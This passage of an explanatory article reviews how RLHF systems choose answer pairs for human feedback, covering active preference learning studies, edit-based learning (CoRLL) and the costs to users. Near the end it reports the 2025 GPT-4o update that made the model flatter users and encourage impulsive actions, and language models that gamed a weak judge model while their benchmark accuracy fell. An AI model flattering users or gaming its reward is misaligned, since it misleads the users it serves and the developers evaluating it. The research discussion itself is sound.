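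With only one feature, a near tie is never the best comparison, because a larger feature difference also means a larger score gap. If the weight is 1, the information is 0.20 at a feature difference of 1, peaks at about 0.44 near 2.4, and falls to 0.28 at 4. At the peak, people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 92% of the time.

When answers are scored on many features, two very different answers can get the same score. If a short, blunt answer and a long, thorough one score the same, people's choices between them show how they weigh brevity against detail.

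### Getting answers that differ

A system can choose an informative pair only if the model has written answers that differ. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT comparison in which the two answers had very similar content.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model that always takes the most likely token gives the same answer to a prompt every time. In a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues instead drew each token from the five most likely, in proportion to the model's probabilities, when they collected feedback (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). The answer shown was therefore a perturbed version of the one the model would otherwise have given. When they tested the trained model, they went back to taking the most likely token.

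Such a perturbation can be much larger than a swap. If a model picks a token other than its most likely one 5% of the time, a 100-token answer contains five such picks on average, and fewer than 1% of answers that long contain none. Each of these picks also changes the context for everything that follows, and one word can reverse a piece of advice.

Random sampling is also a slow way to find unusual answers that people might like. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most newer methods add a bonus to the training objective to encourage a wider range of answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) contrasts this deliberate exploration with "passive" methods that rely on chance. Some of the theory resembles the regret bounds for coactive learning. For instance, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration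 for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a sampling scheme and proves that its regret depends only polynomially on the parameters of the mathematical model.

### Do chosen pairs beat random ones?

Researchers disagree about which pairs to choose, partly because they want different things from the labels. Shen and colleagues wanted an accurate reward model. They recommend choosing the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the total information,

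$$\det \sum_i s_i(1-s_i)\,z_i z_i^\top$$

The determinant is large only if the pairs differ in many directions, so this rule avoids repeatedly choosing similar pairs. In tests of eight rules, with three language models and two datasets, it gave the best and most stable results. Other reward models supplied the labels in place of people.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to put every pair of answers in the right order, so the size of the gap between two answers does not matter once its sign is clear. Suppose a learner estimates one gap as 3, give or take 2, and another as 0.3, give or take 0.5. The next label should go to the second pair, because the sign of the first gap is already clear even though its estimate is less precise. The drawback is that this directs labels to near ties, where a mistake harms users least.

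When a reward model predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer one answer to another, it may not have learned what they prefer, or people may be evenly split. More labels help only in the first case. Asghari and colleagues distinguish the two cases by having 100 small networks each predict the choice. If all of them predict 50%, there is little left to learn, but if half predict 90% and half 10%, a label will show which half is wrong. For each prompt, the system samples 16 answers and chooses the pair for which the networks' predictions vary most.

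One prompt asked whether a comment about the water in foods was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. But the two methods differed in more than how they chose pairs. The ordinary method collected all its labels before training, on answers from the original model, while the new one updated the model after every 64 prompts and used an altered training rule. A fairer test of pair selection is the comparison with the paper's other online version, which chose two of the 16 answers at random. The new method beat that version too, but the paper reports the tenfold reduction in labels only against the ordinary method. It also projects a thousandfold reduction at a million labels by extending the fitted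 curves far beyond the data.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested which pairs of answers make the best training data for the language model itself. For each prompt, 30 models wrote answers, and a language model judged the selected pair. The researchers then used the same data to train a reward model and an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained the language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows how much each model's benchmark score rose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

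| How the method chose each pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain choice | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that both seem good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| A probable best against a probable worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Compared with choosing pairs at random, choosing uncertain pairs made little difference to the reward model but produced worse training data for the language model. A likely reason is that DPO moves the model towards the chosen answer. When two answers are about equally good, the label is almost random, so the model moves in an almost random direction. Pairs in which one answer is clearly better reveal less about people's exact preferences but train the model more reliably.

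The language model did better when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for their large gaps than on 60,000 random pairs. More than half of the best new rule's advantage over random pairs came from one of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, which is meant to reflect human preferences. Random pairs also did much better with two other training algorithms, but only in large numbers.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested choosing the prompts on which the model was most uncertain and then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gaps. This did not reliably beat choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. Selection did protect a small 2-billion-parameter model, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs.

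The two studies may differ because of where their answers came from. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models of varying quality, so there were large gaps in quality to find, while Oh and colleagues took all their answers from the model they were training. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Pair selection can therefore save many labels, but this depends on the supply of answers and on what the labels are for. Most of the evidence also comes from studies that used models instead of people to label answers, including those by Shen, Asghari, Melikidze, Oh and their colleagues. Asghari's simulated judge chose answers using the same Bradley-Terry formula that the learner assumed. People may become tired or careless when every comparison is difficult. They also differ in expertise, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026),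 a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, describes methods that choose the annotator along with the pair.

### Learning from edits to a single draft

In 2024, Tucker and colleagues proposed CoRLL, an algorithm that writes one draft, such as a reply to a customer's complaint, instead of two answers to compare. The user edits the draft before sending it. As in coactive learning, the edited version only has to be better than the draft.

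The original regret bound for coactive learning assumed that utility was linear, which is unrealistic for a language model. Tucker and colleagues extended it to any learner that ranks pairs of texts. Let $L_T$ be the learner's total loss over $T$ rounds, where misordering a pair costs the difference in utility between the two texts and ordering it correctly earns the same amount back. Then

$$REG_T \leq \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{L_T}{\alpha T}$$

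By the definition of slack, regret is at most the average improvement from users' edits plus the average slack, both divided by $\alpha$. The system shows its highest-scoring draft, so it has always ranked the draft at least as high as the edited version, and each improvement is therefore exactly the learner's loss on that pair. For the preference perceptron, $L_T$ is at most $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$, which gives the earlier bound. No such limit exists for a large neural network, so designers can try to reduce $L_T$, but the theorem does not guarantee that regret will fall.

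Finding the highest-scoring text is also impossible in practice, because there are far too many to check. CoRLL approximates it as follows:

1. The current model, $\pi$, writes $k$ drafts for prompt $x$.
2. The system shows the draft with the highest implicit reward, $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a constant.
3. The user edits the draft.
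4. DPO updates the model to raise the implicit reward of the edited version relative to the draft.

In small experiments with film reviews, three drafts worked better than one, but more than three added little. The larger experiments used only one draft, to save computing power.

Tucker and colleagues simulated the user with an expert model they had trained for each task, so no people took part. In some runs, the expert rewrote only the end of a draft, and the learner improved even when only the last five tokens of a summary were changed. In others, the expert wrote several complete texts and returned the one that was only slightly better than the draft.

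The researchers compared these complete texts with conventional feedback, in which the expert's scores determined which of the learner's own two answers was better. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Slightly better texts | Same, with errors | Choices between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 7 billion | 67.4% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
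| Helpful assistant | 13 billion | 58.8% | 58.9% | 54.4% |

In the column with errors, the expert sometimes returned a text worse than the draft. This happened more often as the learner improved, and by the end more than 35% of the preferences for summaries and more than 45% for the assistant were wrong. The errors seem to have done little harm, but they were as mild as the simulation allowed, because the expert returned its best alternative when it had nothing better than the draft. A real user might make worse errors, such as inserting a false claim or deleting an important warning.

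The comparison with choices also favours CoRLL, because the improved texts came from an expert model and could contain things the learner would not have written. Edits do have this advantage, but its size depends on how good the editor is. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of feedback suit different products. People edit drafts they intend to use, but few would rewrite a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis.

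An edit can show where a draft went wrong and what should replace it. A choice between two answers shows only which one the person preferred, but it can confirm that the model's top-ranked answer is right. CoRLL, which learns from edits, makes no update when a simulated user cannot improve a draft. In practice, a user may leave a draft unedited because it is excellent or because they are in a hurry.

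Random sampling may help with this. When CoRLL shows a single randomly sampled draft, as in the larger experiments, the model may already rate the user's edited version higher than the draft, and the edit then confirms that ranking. Tucker and colleagues regard such feedback as less informative because it does not reveal a mistake. But in the two-document example, such confirmation allowed a noisy learner to keep the correct order.

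### What a second answer costs its reader

When a search engine swaps two neighboring results, both stay on the page, each one place from where it would have been. But if a chatbot shows only an experimental answer, the user never sees the usual one. Showing both answers solves this and makes the experiment visible to the user, but it adds reading time. A second answer of 300 words takes another 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute.

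The extra work is much smaller for short pieces of code. Copilot Arena's users took a median of seven seconds to vote. But they had to wait for the slower of the two models, and they accepted completions less often when the wait was longer. Chi and colleagues cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by choosing faster pairs of models more often. Copilot Arena served about 390 suggestions for every vote, so even a small inconvenience could affect many people for each vote.

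Some ChatGPT users dislike being asked to choose. In *Stupid Feature*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complains about having to choose between two nearly identical answers or two wrong ones. Another describes getting two conflicting answers, regenerating the response to escape the choice, and once hitting the hourly message limit. A few forum posts cannot show how common such complaints are, but they point to a problem with informative pairs. In the water example, "positive" and "Neutral." cannot both be right. The user probably asked because they didn't know the answer, so they may have no idea which to believe.

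Paid annotators can compare risky answers, such as unusual medical advice, without relying on them, so they are better placed than users to judge such answers. But they may not want the same things as users, and they often judge answers to questions they did not ask. Developers could leave the riskier comparisons to annotators and ask users only about differences in style or length, where neither answer is likely to mislead them.

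### When people prefer the wrong answer

Even an unbiased record of people's choices shows only their preferences, and they may prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one. Shuffling the order of the answers does not help, because confident wording moves with its answer, just as a misleading snippet moves with its search result. Suppose 60% of people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. After 100 comparisons, the wrong answer will be ahead about 97% of the time. Collecting more labels would make the reward model more certain that the wrong answer is better, and better pair selection could make this happen sooner.

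Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and that both may be wrong. People also tend to favor flattery, length and certain kinds of formatting, and a model can learn from their choices to produce these.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users were rating single answers, so pair selection did not cause the problem, but comparisons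 also record what people like at the time.

Artificial judges can be misled as well. When Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model as the judge, some language models beat their original versions in more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Changing how the pairs of answers were chosen did not reliably prevent this.

When a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics, developers can label the correct answer as the better one without asking people. For other questions, Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI system could explain why one answer is better and a person could check the explanation. This might help people notice errors they would otherwise miss, but the explanation could be persuasive and wrong.
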